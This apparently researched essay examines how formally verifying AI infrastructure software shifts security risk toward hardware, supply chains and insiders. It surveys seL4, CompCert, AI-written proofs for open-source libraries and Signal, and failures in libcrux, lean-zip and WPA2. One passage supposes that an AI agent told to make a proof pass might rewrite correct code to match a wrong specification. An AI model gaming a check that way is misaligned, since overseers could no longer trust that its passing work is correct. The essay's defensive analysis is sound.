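# Where AI security risk moves once software is formally verified

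## What a formal proof guarantees, and what AI infrastructure is made of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. A computer checks the proof, and the result holds for every input that the proof's model covers, whereas testing tries only some of them. For decades engineers reserved it for small, critical programs, such as operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries, because proofs took so much labour. AI systems that write proofs sharply reduced that labour in 2026, and verifying much of the software that trains, stores and serves AI models is now a practical proposal.

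The software in an AI company's infrastructure protects things that people want to steal or sabotage. An attacker who finds no exploitable bug in it can still bribe an engineer, tamper with a chip or talk a help desk into resetting a password. To judge how much risk would remain, and whether proofs would shift some of it to these other routes, we need to know what a proof establishes and which parts of the infrastructure it could cover.

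### A proof about sixteen slots

Suppose a program keeps sixteen values in a buffer, a row of memory slots numbered 0 to 15. A user sends a number i, and the program returns the value in slot i. If i is 16 or more, the program reads memory beyond the buffer, which might hold somebody's password. Memory-safety bugs like this one account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. The usual fix is a bounds check, `if (i < 16) { r = a[i]; }`.

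A specification states precisely what a program must do or must never do. In this example, the program must never read a slot outside 0 to 15. From the program and the specification, a verification tool derives a proof obligation, a formula that must be true for the program to meet the specification: for every i that can reach the read, 0 ≤ i and i < 16. The upper limit holds because the program reaches the read only when i < 16, and the lower limit holds because i is an unsigned number and cannot be negative. If the programmer had typed `i <= 16`, the obligation would fail at exactly one value, 16, and no proof would exist. A tester could easily miss that value. If i is a 64-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and a machine testing a billion per second would need nearly six centuries to try them all.

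Some languages build in the obligation to prove that an array lookup is within bounds. Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, requires a proof that "i is less than the size of the array" for ordinary array lookups. The proof makes a run-time check unnecessary, so Lean performs none. In Lean's *Interlude*, a tutorial chapter, a program looks up index 3 of a three-item list. Lean cannot prove that 3 < 3, so the program does not compile. For a correct lookup, a small proof-writing routine called a tactic often constructs the proof automatically.

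The proof checker is the program that checks each step of a finished proof against fixed rules of logic. Its verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. An unreliable AI system can therefore produce reliable proofs, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

A program can satisfy its specification and still do harm. The specification above allows the program to give one user the contents of slot 7 even if that slot belongs to another user. A stronger specification would include who owns each slot. Functional correctness is stronger still, because it fixes the program's whole behaviour, so the code does what the specification describes and nothing more.

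### If the assumptions hold

A formal proof of a program shows that, if the proof's assumptions hold, the program meets its specification on every input. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) explains that the proof covers only the stated properties, within one model of the system, and only if the stated assumptions hold in reality.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, show how much depends on that "if", using a bounds check very like the one above. Modern processors save time by guessing the result of a test and continuing before the result is known. Suppose i is 20 and the processor guesses that the test will pass. It fetches the memory where slot 20 would be before it has finished comparing 20 with 16. It then discards the value, but the fetch leaves a trace in the cache, the chip's small store of recently used data, and an attacker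 who times later memory accesses can recover information from that trace. This attack, called Spectre, became public in January 2018. A proof that the program never reads outside the buffer is still valid after Spectre, because it is about a model of the processor that doesn't include guessing.

Both defenders and attackers can therefore use a proof to see where to look for weaknesses. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein's 2009 explanation of the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart from one another). The proof took 7,500 lines of C code out of consideration and left only the assumptions, which Klein said are "where you would have to look" to attack the proven properties.

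The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proof's conclusion to hold in practice. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* covers most of it item by item. The table adds the specification and the compiler, which must be trusted for seL4 only on some processors.

| Part | Why the conclusion depends on it |
|---|---|
| Specification | A proof against the wrong statement establishes the wrong thing |
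| Proof checker and its logic | A faulty checker could accept a false proof |
| Compiler and linker | They turn the source code into the machine code that actually runs |
| Hand-written assembly, about 340 lines on ARM chips | It handles entry to and exit from the kernel, and the proof about the C code does not reach it |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | The proof starts from a kernel already loaded and in a consistent state |
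| Processor and memory | A faulty or tampered chip departs from the model of the chip |
| Management of caches and address translation | The model leaves these mechanisms out and presumes that the kernel handles them correctly |
| Devices with direct memory access | They can overwrite the kernel without going through the processor |
| Absence of side channels outside the model | Secrets can leak through timing, which the secrecy proof does not cover |

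The seL4 developers think a wrong assumption about the machine is much more likely to cause trouble than a faulty proof checker. They also keep testing verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they meant, according to seL4's account of the proofs. Direct memory access probably matters more in an AI data centre than almost anywhere else, because the accelerators and network cards there constantly move data in and out of memory on their own. The proof carries over only if somebody verifies the drivers for those devices too. Some assumptions also depend on how the operator runs the system. In the version that Murray and van Oorschot examined, seL4's proof about information flow held only if the operator disabled device interrupts.

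The compiler is on the list because it translates the source code programmers write into the machine code processors run. A proof about C source applies to the machine code only if that translation is faithful, and compilers sometimes make mistakes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a compilation error in an earlier version of the Linux kernel that could have let attackers raise their own privileges.

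One way to close the gap is to verify the compiler. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source does. Anything proved about the source's behaviour therefore also holds for the machine code, but any bug in the source remains. The seL4 team instead used an ordinary compiler, GCC, and then proved that the machine code it produced matches the C. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) describes this proof, which aims to remove the compiler from the list of assumptions. The method works on some processor types and with the right compiler settings. Both approaches still require trusting the chip.

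### The AI infrastructure stack

AI infrastructure software is the software beneath and around a model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes most of its layers and the hardware under them. The lowest layer consists of accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic for training and inference (running a trained model to get answers). High-speed links join thousands of them into something close to a single machine. The next layer is firmware, the low-level programs that start and manage the hardware. Some of it runs on the baseboard management controller, a separate processor on the server's main board that lets administrators restart the machine or change its start-up settings remotely, independently of the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation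 of the operating system.

The software above the firmware includes the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and the drivers and toolkits, such as Nvidia's CUDA, that let programs use the accelerators. Engineers write training programs with deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch. Schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes assign jobs to machines. Storage systems hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At the top, an inference server runs the finished model, and a gateway receives users' requests, limits their rate and routes them. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) sorts this software by function, and its categories also include document retrieval, fine-tuning, and the planning and memory of AI agents.

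The layers share many components. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training and serving often start from the same base image, a bundle of libraries and settings, and that a single build system may publish code, export models and deploy the serving configuration. An attacker who compromises the shared base can reach data, training and serving together. A proof about the inference server alone would offer little protection against an attacker who got in through the driver beneath it.

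Verifying all of this would be an enormous job. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, while the verified seL4 kernel has about ten thousand. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mostly proposes proofs for the components that keep things apart, such as hypervisors, network configurations and access controls. It also suggests a proven upper limit on how much data a machine can send out. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying the weights out through that machine takes about a thousand days, whatever software the attacker controls on the inner side of the limit.

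### What attackers want from it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains that they are valuable because someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which RAND thinks it may be possible to infer from the weights.

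An attacker may want to sabotage a model rather than steal it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, counts the inputs to a model among the critical assets because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor in it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* likewise lists interference with training runs alongside theft.

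Users' data is also at risk, because people type confidential information into chatbots. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a 2023 bug in ChatGPT's serving system that exposed some users' data to others. It also surveyed five widely used AI frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, and found that each had a large codebase with exploitable vulnerabilities.

Some attackers want the computing power. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes inference servers that operators leave open without authentication, which lets strangers run their own work on expensive GPUs and may also let them copy or poison the models. This is a configuration error, so a proof about the server's code would prevent it only if the specification ruled out running without authentication.

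None of these proofs covers the model's own behaviour. A verified serving system could guarantee that each answer goes only to the user who asked, but not that the answer is true or that it won't help somebody build a weapon. No specification for those properties is nearly as precise as "never read outside slots 0 to 15". Theft is possible even when the software is correct. In distillation, which Guo and Tomlinson list among the threats, an attacker sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the replies, and flawless serving software would deliver every reply. Proofs can still constrain a model from outside. Gekker and colleagues want them for AI agents in particular, to limit which systems an agent can reach regardless of what it attempts.

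### Risk that stays and risk that moves

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates) make up 15 of the 38, and RAND concludes that strong security against one category does not protect a company from the others. A count of methods is a poor measure of risk, but it does show how much lies beyond any proof about the company's code. Four routes come up most often:

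- Hardware: an attacker tampers with chips or firmware, or reads secrets from physical side effects such as timing and power use.
- Supply chains: an attacker tampers with software, data, models or parts before they reach the company.
- Insiders: a person with legitimate access misuses it.
- Deceived staff: an attacker tricks an employee into giving access or taking a harmful action, which security specialists call social engineering.

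Suppose an AI company can expect ten serious break-ins over some period, six through software flaws and four by these other routes (the figures are made up). The company verifies its software, and the proofs block five of the six break-ins through software flaws, but the sixth still succeeds through code that nobody verified.

| Break-ins | Before the proofs | After, if nobody switches | After, if two blocked attackers switch and succeed |
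|---|---|---|---|
| Through software flaws | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| By other routes | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Share by other routes | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Residual risk is the risk left after a defence is in place. Here it is five break-ins if no attacker switches methods, and seven if two switch to, say, bribery. The proofs never covered five of those seven, and the company would have suffered them anyway. Only the two bribery cases are displaced risk, which is risk that moved because the software route closed. Concentration is the rising share in the bottom row, which goes from 40% to 80% even when no attacker switches methods, because the total number of break-ins has fallen.

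After software is verified, the share of incidents involving staff, suppliers or hardware can rise even if attackers have not moved to those targets. If four of the five incidents reported after verification are of this kind, and there were also four before, their share has risen only because there are fewer software incidents. This is concentration, and it does not show displacement. Showing displacement requires comparing the number of these incidents with a reasonable estimate of how many would have happened without the proofs.

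Displacement could reduce or even cancel the benefit of the proofs. If the proofs block B break-ins and a fraction d of those attackers succeed by another route, the company avoids B × (1 − d) break-ins, here 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3. A displaced attack may do more damage than the one it replaces, so let h be the damage from the displaced attack divided by the damage the blocked attack would have done. Verification leaves the company worse off only if d × h is greater than 1. With d at 0.4, a displaced attack would have to do more than 2.5 times the damage of the one it replaces.

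## Which infrastructure software has been verified, and how the proofs held up

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof of functional correctness for the seL4 microkernel. The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request from a program, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof also rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer errors. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that testing found 16 bugs before the proof of the C code began, and that the proof found another 144.

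*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C at 20 person-years. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, about 165,000 lines of proof show that the code matches the specification, and libraries and generated proofs bring the total to some 200,000, or 23 lines for each line of C. When the team added a new way for programs to reply to messages, redoing the affected proofs took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A statement ten times as long would then need about a hundred times as much proof, which helps explain why nobody attempted to verify Linux.

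CompCert, the verified C compiler, needed less proof for its size. According to Donaldson, its 42,000 lines of Coq (a proof system now called Rocq) include about 6,000 for the compiler and 32,000 for the correctness proof. The other 4,000 define the languages the compiler reads, uses internally and produces. The definitions of C and of the chip's instructions belong to the trusted computing base, because if either were wrong, the proof would apply to a different language.

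Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. The few they found in CompCert were in unverified parts, such as the front end that reads the source code. About six CPU-years of testing found no wrong translation by CompCert's verified middle stages, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. This is some of the best evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover.

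Human attackers tested verified software in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012 (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS Program*). First, a red team (hackers working for the defenders) took over a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and did the same for Little Bird, Boeing's unmanned helicopter. On Little Bird's mission computer, they used seL4 to keep programs in separate partitions. They gave the red team full administrator rights in one partition, which ran Linux and handled the camera, and six weeks to break out. The red team could crash its own partition but could not reach the others or disturb the flight.

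The result is relevant to AI infrastructure because the red team started inside the machine, much as malicious code on a shared AI server would. But only one team took part, and it had six weeks and attacked only software. A hostile state could spend years attacking the same system and also target its suppliers and staff.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

For over a decade after seL4, verified software consisted of small, expensive projects. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. A library is code that other programs use for a common job, such as reading an XML file or decompressing data. A memory bug in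 a library may let anyone who supplies a file attack the program that opens it.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs to see what crashes. Fuzzing needs a harness, a short test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into specifications. A fuzzer picks one input b and checks that the harness, run on b, exits normally. The theorem makes the same claim about every b:

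*For every input b smaller than 64 MB, the harness run on b exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes no-crash proofs for 239 harnesses, or entry points, across 123 libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's small core program checked them.

Using the harnesses saved people from writing hundreds of specifications by hand, but each theorem proves only the property that an existing test checked. A decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing would satisfy that property unless the harness also asserted that the output matched the original file. Functions that no harness calls have no proof.

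OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs for the whole project at about 180 million lines of Rocq. For a single compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, it gives about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, so the proofs are no more compact than seL4's. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, while EconoTimes reports that this project took a few weeks. Lines are a crude measure and machine-written proofs tend to be wordy, but even if nine-tenths of the text were padding, the project would still have needed far less human labour.

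Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, OpenNET reports. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML. Separately, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for zlib, a common compression format. This is a stronger kind of result because it covers the code's output as well as whether it crashes.

The 123-library result is limited by its model of the computer. According to EconoTimes, each program in that model runs on a RISC-V processor, uses a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), has a fixed memory budget and contains all its libraries in one file. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM chips and load glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, as a separate file. Anthropic acknowledges this in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal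 Verification* (Leip, 2026). Theorems about RISC-V machine code do not carry over to the x86 version of a library, but repairs to the C source do, so for most users the bug fixes are probably more useful today than the theorems. Claude also failed to prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes to their code, and has invited others to check the work.

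Leip's own project, a collaboration between the security firm Zellic and V12, shows what closing that gap involves. The two groups have been building a model of x86 programs under Linux since mid-September 2026. Before a simple C program reaches its first line on x86 with glibc, the processor executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as on RISC-V with musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version for the team's processor, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the musl version on RISC-V.

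By 30 October the team had a proof about an x86 program's run from launch to exit, which Leip believes is the first published proof of this kind. It assumes one particular processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It covers only single-threaded programs that contain their own copy of glibc. But AI-assisted researchers reached this result in about six weeks, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

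### Signal's encryption code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs about software. Its first target was the code behind the messaging app Signal. A messaging protocol is a set of rules for exchanging keys and messages, and a programmer can make mistakes when implementing sound rules. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. As with the 123 libraries, verifying the compiled program means that users don't have to trust the compiler.

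Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal cover a small test program, not the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the program covers one-to-one sessions and messaging but not the rest of libsignal, Signal's code library. Human experts decided which security properties to prove, and AI agents found the proofs. A flaw in the rest of libsignal could still expose a user's messages, as could someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

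Published figures for the size of the proof differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri give more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes reports that the study generated about 6.5 million. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, also gives a figure above six million, and adds that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase, which would leave the rest for a machine to check. If the 1% applies to the whole proof development, people still had between 30,000 and 65,000 lines to review, several times the length of seL4's C code. Engineers can verify bigger programs when proofs take less work, but those programs usually have longer specifications for people to review.

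DeepMind tested whether its specification was strong enough to catch real mistakes. According to Schock, the team put two old, repaired bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the AI stopped too early. If the specification had been too weak, the faulty copies would have passed. Two known bugs are a small sample, but outsiders can now look for holes themselves because DeepMind has put the verification files on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026).

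### Verified parts of the cloud

AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers, some of which have used proofs in their own products for years. Amazon's experience shows how hard it can be to keep a proof working. Amazon Web Services made heavy use of Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications beside the code and an automatic solver looks for a proof that the code meets them. The solver relies on rules of thumb, so renaming a variable can make it fail on code it previously accepted. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon's engineers that verified code stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. In Amazon's verified authorization engine, which decides who may do what, the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed releases.

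Amazon has also used Lean, where a proof spells out its steps and depends less on whether an automated solver happens to succeed. Slides by de Moura, who created Lean, describe work on Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. Cedar's validator checks rules before anyone uses them. Amazon took 18 person-days to prove that the validator is sound, meaning that the rules it accepts will not cause the kinds of error it is meant to catch. An administrator can still write a valid rule that gives the wrong person access to a model's weights.

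Microsoft is verifying new code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and in its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, programmers write the new algorithms in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and the proofs connect this code to a mathematical specification. The code is hard to reason about because programmers optimise it heavily for different chips. De Moura's slides add that it keeps changing and that the proof team has to keep up with the rewrites. So far the team seems to manage. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." By contrast, the seL4 team needed a person-year for one new feature, but cryptographic routines have unusually clear specifications.

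### Software that trains and serves models

Proofs about AI infrastructure itself are much less advanced. GPUVerify, an early example that Donaldson worked on, checks the small programs that run on graphics chips. Thousands of threads execute such a program at once. If two threads use the same memory location, at least one writes to it and nothing fixes their order, the result may depend on which thread gets there first. GPUVerify tries to prove automatically that these data races cannot happen. Donaldson's team chose this property because they thought it was narrow enough to automate, but they still had trouble with fragile solvers. A program without data races can still compute the wrong answer or expose one user's data to another.

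In 2026 Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and EPFL, a Swiss university, started a project called Keystone, with money from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They plan to use AI and proof assistants to build verified software, especially the infrastructure for serving language models. Because they are writing new software, they can design it to be easier to prove things about, which Anthropic and Theorem could not do with the 123 libraries. They will then have to persuade companies to replace the fast serving software they already run. Donaldson presents Keystone as a way to find out how much formal methods can deliver in practice, so it is better treated as an experiment than as a defence AI companies can count on.

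AI developers have also begun to use formal methods on their own tools. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code programming tool at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the company's toolkit for building AI agents in formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the toolkit was correct. The AI had written a formal model of the code, and a proof about the model applies to the code only if the two match. The exercise was still useful because describing code precisely can expose mistakes in it.

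A different kind of proof applies to a language model's individual answers. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic reports progress on FlashProve, a system that produces zkSNARKs for language models. These are short cryptographic certificates that a computation was carried out correctly, and a recipient can check one without repeating the computation. The check could reveal that a server had used the wrong model, even if the cause was a hardware fault that a proof about the server's software would miss. The certificate would not stop anyone from copying the model's weights.

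### What remains unverified

The table compares the layers of an AI company's infrastructure with the projects above.

| Layer | Closest verified software | What the proofs leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | None of these projects | Start-up code, management controllers and the accelerators' own firmware |
| Operating system and hypervisor | seL4; the zlib code in Linux | Nearly all of Linux, and the hypervisors that clouds use |
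| Drivers and accelerator toolkits | GPUVerify, for data races in single GPU programs | The drivers, the GPU compilers and toolkits such as CUDA |
| General-purpose libraries | The 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | x86 and ARM versions, wrong outputs, functions without a harness |
| Encryption | SymCrypt's new Rust code; the Signal test program | Older code, and theft of the keys |
| Access control | Amazon's authorization engine and Cedar | Mistakes in the rules that customers write |
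| Training frameworks, schedulers and storage | None of these projects | PyTorch, Slurm, Kubernetes and the systems that hold checkpoints |
| Model serving | Keystone, in progress | The serving software that companies run today |

The gaps are largest in concurrent software. The 123-library proofs and Zellic's x86 proof both cover single-threaded programs. Model-serving software handles many users' requests at once on many accelerators, and a training run can involve thousands of machines, any of which may fail partway through. The order of events varies from run to run, and a proof has to hold for every possible order. Ten threads that each take ten steps can interleave in more than 10^92 ways.

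Verified software still depends on unverified software. The blogger kirancodes had an AI agent run more than 105 million fuzzing tests on lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. The agent found no memory vulnerability in the verified code, but found one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs. An AI company that ran a verified access-control system on ordinary Linux would depend on far more unverified code than lean-zip does.

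### How far experts expect verification to spread

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. Kleppmann argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a model can try again whenever the checker rejects its work. Kleppmann also thinks AI will increase the demand for proofs, since people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review it all themselves. Events since then support the idea that AI reduces the effort of writing proofs. Donaldson, who had largely given up on large-scale proofs, now thinks that projects that once required heroic effort might soon become routine, and dates the change to the best models of late 2025.

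*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It considers widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines the lower-risk targets, provided the project uses AI tools and has a concrete plan to get people to adopt the verified version. Linux is about 200 times that size. The paper also recommends other defences that can cover larger codebases and deliver results sooner. The 123-library project weakens the case for the limit somewhat, because it covered a great deal of code in a few weeks, but it proved a simple property of many separate programs. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for one enormous program with interdependent parts.

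Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the scarce skill will be choosing the right specification, assumptions and model of the system. Their company sells that skill, but the 2026 projects support their argument. Anthropic and Theorem moved quickly because fuzzing engineers had already written the tests, and DeepMind still needed people to choose Signal's security properties. Before anyone could verify a scheduler that shares thousands of accelerators among several teams, somebody would have to write down exactly what each team may learn about the others' work.

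In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued, in a passage Donaldson quotes, that engineers who change a verified program may well find the new proof as hard as the first. This objection was strong while people wrote the proofs, but it is much weaker if an AI system can redo them in a few hours after each edit, and SymCrypt is an early sign that this may happen. But AI companies change their training and serving code constantly, and when a change gives the software a new purpose, somebody has to revise the specification as well as the proof. Components whose job stays the same for years, such as hypervisors, encryption and access control, are therefore likely to have lasting proofs well before the training and serving code does.

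## How verified software still fails

The few bugs that random testing found in CompCert were in parts nobody had verified, such as its front end. Verified software can also fail because the specification is wrong or because the environment differs from the one the proof assumed. A mathematical assumption the program relies on, such as that signatures are hard to forge, may also turn out to be false.

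### A wrong constant in libcrux

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software, publishes a cryptographic library called libcrux. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, reports that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published the first vulnerabilities it had found in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter could overflow and return to zero, which would make the library reuse a nonce, a number that an encryption scheme must never use twice with the same key.

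Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, where Bhargavan (2026) wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far and invited people to look for some. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, Symbolic Software describes three bugs it then found in the specification and proofs.

The clearest one concerns ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. To shorten its messages, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into d bits and later expands them. The standard expands x to 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

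*expand(x) = ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋*

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct for the compression formula just above in the file, which divides by 3329.

| d | x | Standard | Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas agree on about two-thirds of inputs at d = 11, so Symbolic Software slightly overstated the difference when it wrote that they disagree on every input at all the compression levels it lists.

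The code that users run had the correct formula, so a proof that it matched this specification should have failed, but nobody ran the proof. Cryspen's build settings made the proof checker accept the module without checking it, while the documentation listed the module as verified. The specification for encryption also left out a conversion step. In the third bug, a supporting theorem put a one-bit limit on numbers that can be as large as 4095. The build didn't check that theorem either, because it skipped slow modules by default.

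None of the three bugs made libcrux compute a wrong answer. But they removed the protection against future mistakes, since a programmer could have broken the code without any proof failing. They could also have caused new mistakes, because an AI agent told to make the proof pass might have changed the correct code to match the wrong formula.

Bhargavan's post covers the findings of 5 February but not these three. It notes that libcrux is a pre-release library and that Cryspen documents which modules it has verified. Bhargavan's statement about verified code holds if "code" means only what runs on a user's machine. But a customer who read "formally verified" would reasonably have assumed that someone had run the checker.

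*Verification Theatre*, by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software (2026), gives a final count of thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically.

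### The code next to lean-zip's proofs

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, the compression program whose verified code stood up to fuzzing. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 156-byte ZIP archive that crashed lean-zip. The archive's header gave the size of its compressed contents as several exabytes. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, which requested that much memory without comparing the number with the file's real size.

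The other file triggers the memory flaw in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with 24 for its own records. It holds the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2^64 − 1. If an archive gives its size as 2^64 − 1, the sum should be 2^64 + 23, but the runtime gets 23. It reserves 23 bytes, then writes past the end of them as it reads in the file. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

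A size check in the archive reader would have stopped both files, and a specification for the reader could have required one. But other Lean programs would still have run on the flawed runtime. Proofs about the compiled program, like those for the 123 libraries, can include the runtime because they cover the machine code that executes.

### KRACK and the gap between two proofs

WPA2 is the security protocol that protected nearly all password-protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK. A laptop and a Wi-Fi access point first exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a key. They then encrypt each packet of data with that key and a packet number, which serves as the nonce. The attack works as follows:

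1. The access point sends the third message. The laptop installs the key and sets its packet number to zero.
2. The attacker blocks the laptop's acknowledgement.
3. The access point concludes that its message was lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the packet number to zero, so its next packets reuse old nonces.

The key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, K, and the laptop encrypts a message m by XORing it with K. XORing with K a second time cancels the first. If the laptop encrypts two messages with the same K, the attacker sees m₁ ⊕ K and m₂ ⊕ K. XORing these removes K and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so an attacker who knows or can guess one message can work out the other. The problem was worse on Android 6, where the repeated message made the phone install an all-zero key.

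Researchers had proved both halves of WPA2 secure. A 2005 paper showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages, and other proofs showed that the encryption is secure provided that nonces never repeat. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together. The handshake let nonces repeat, which broke the condition that the encryption proofs relied on. Researchers later modelled the whole protocol, including what an attacker gains from a repeated nonce. They found the attack in their model and proved that certain patches stopped it.

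Operators can also break the conditions a proof depends on, through an update or a setting. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a GPU program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with less memory. Another example is a proof that a storage system survives crashes, which may assume that a disk has saved data when it hasn't. The paper recommends writing such assumptions down, monitoring them and keeping track of versions. AI companies need to do this more than most, because they update drivers, firmware and settings across thousands of machines. A bad setting can create a risk even when the code is perfect, as when operators leave inference servers open to strangers.

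### HAWK and a weak mathematical assumption

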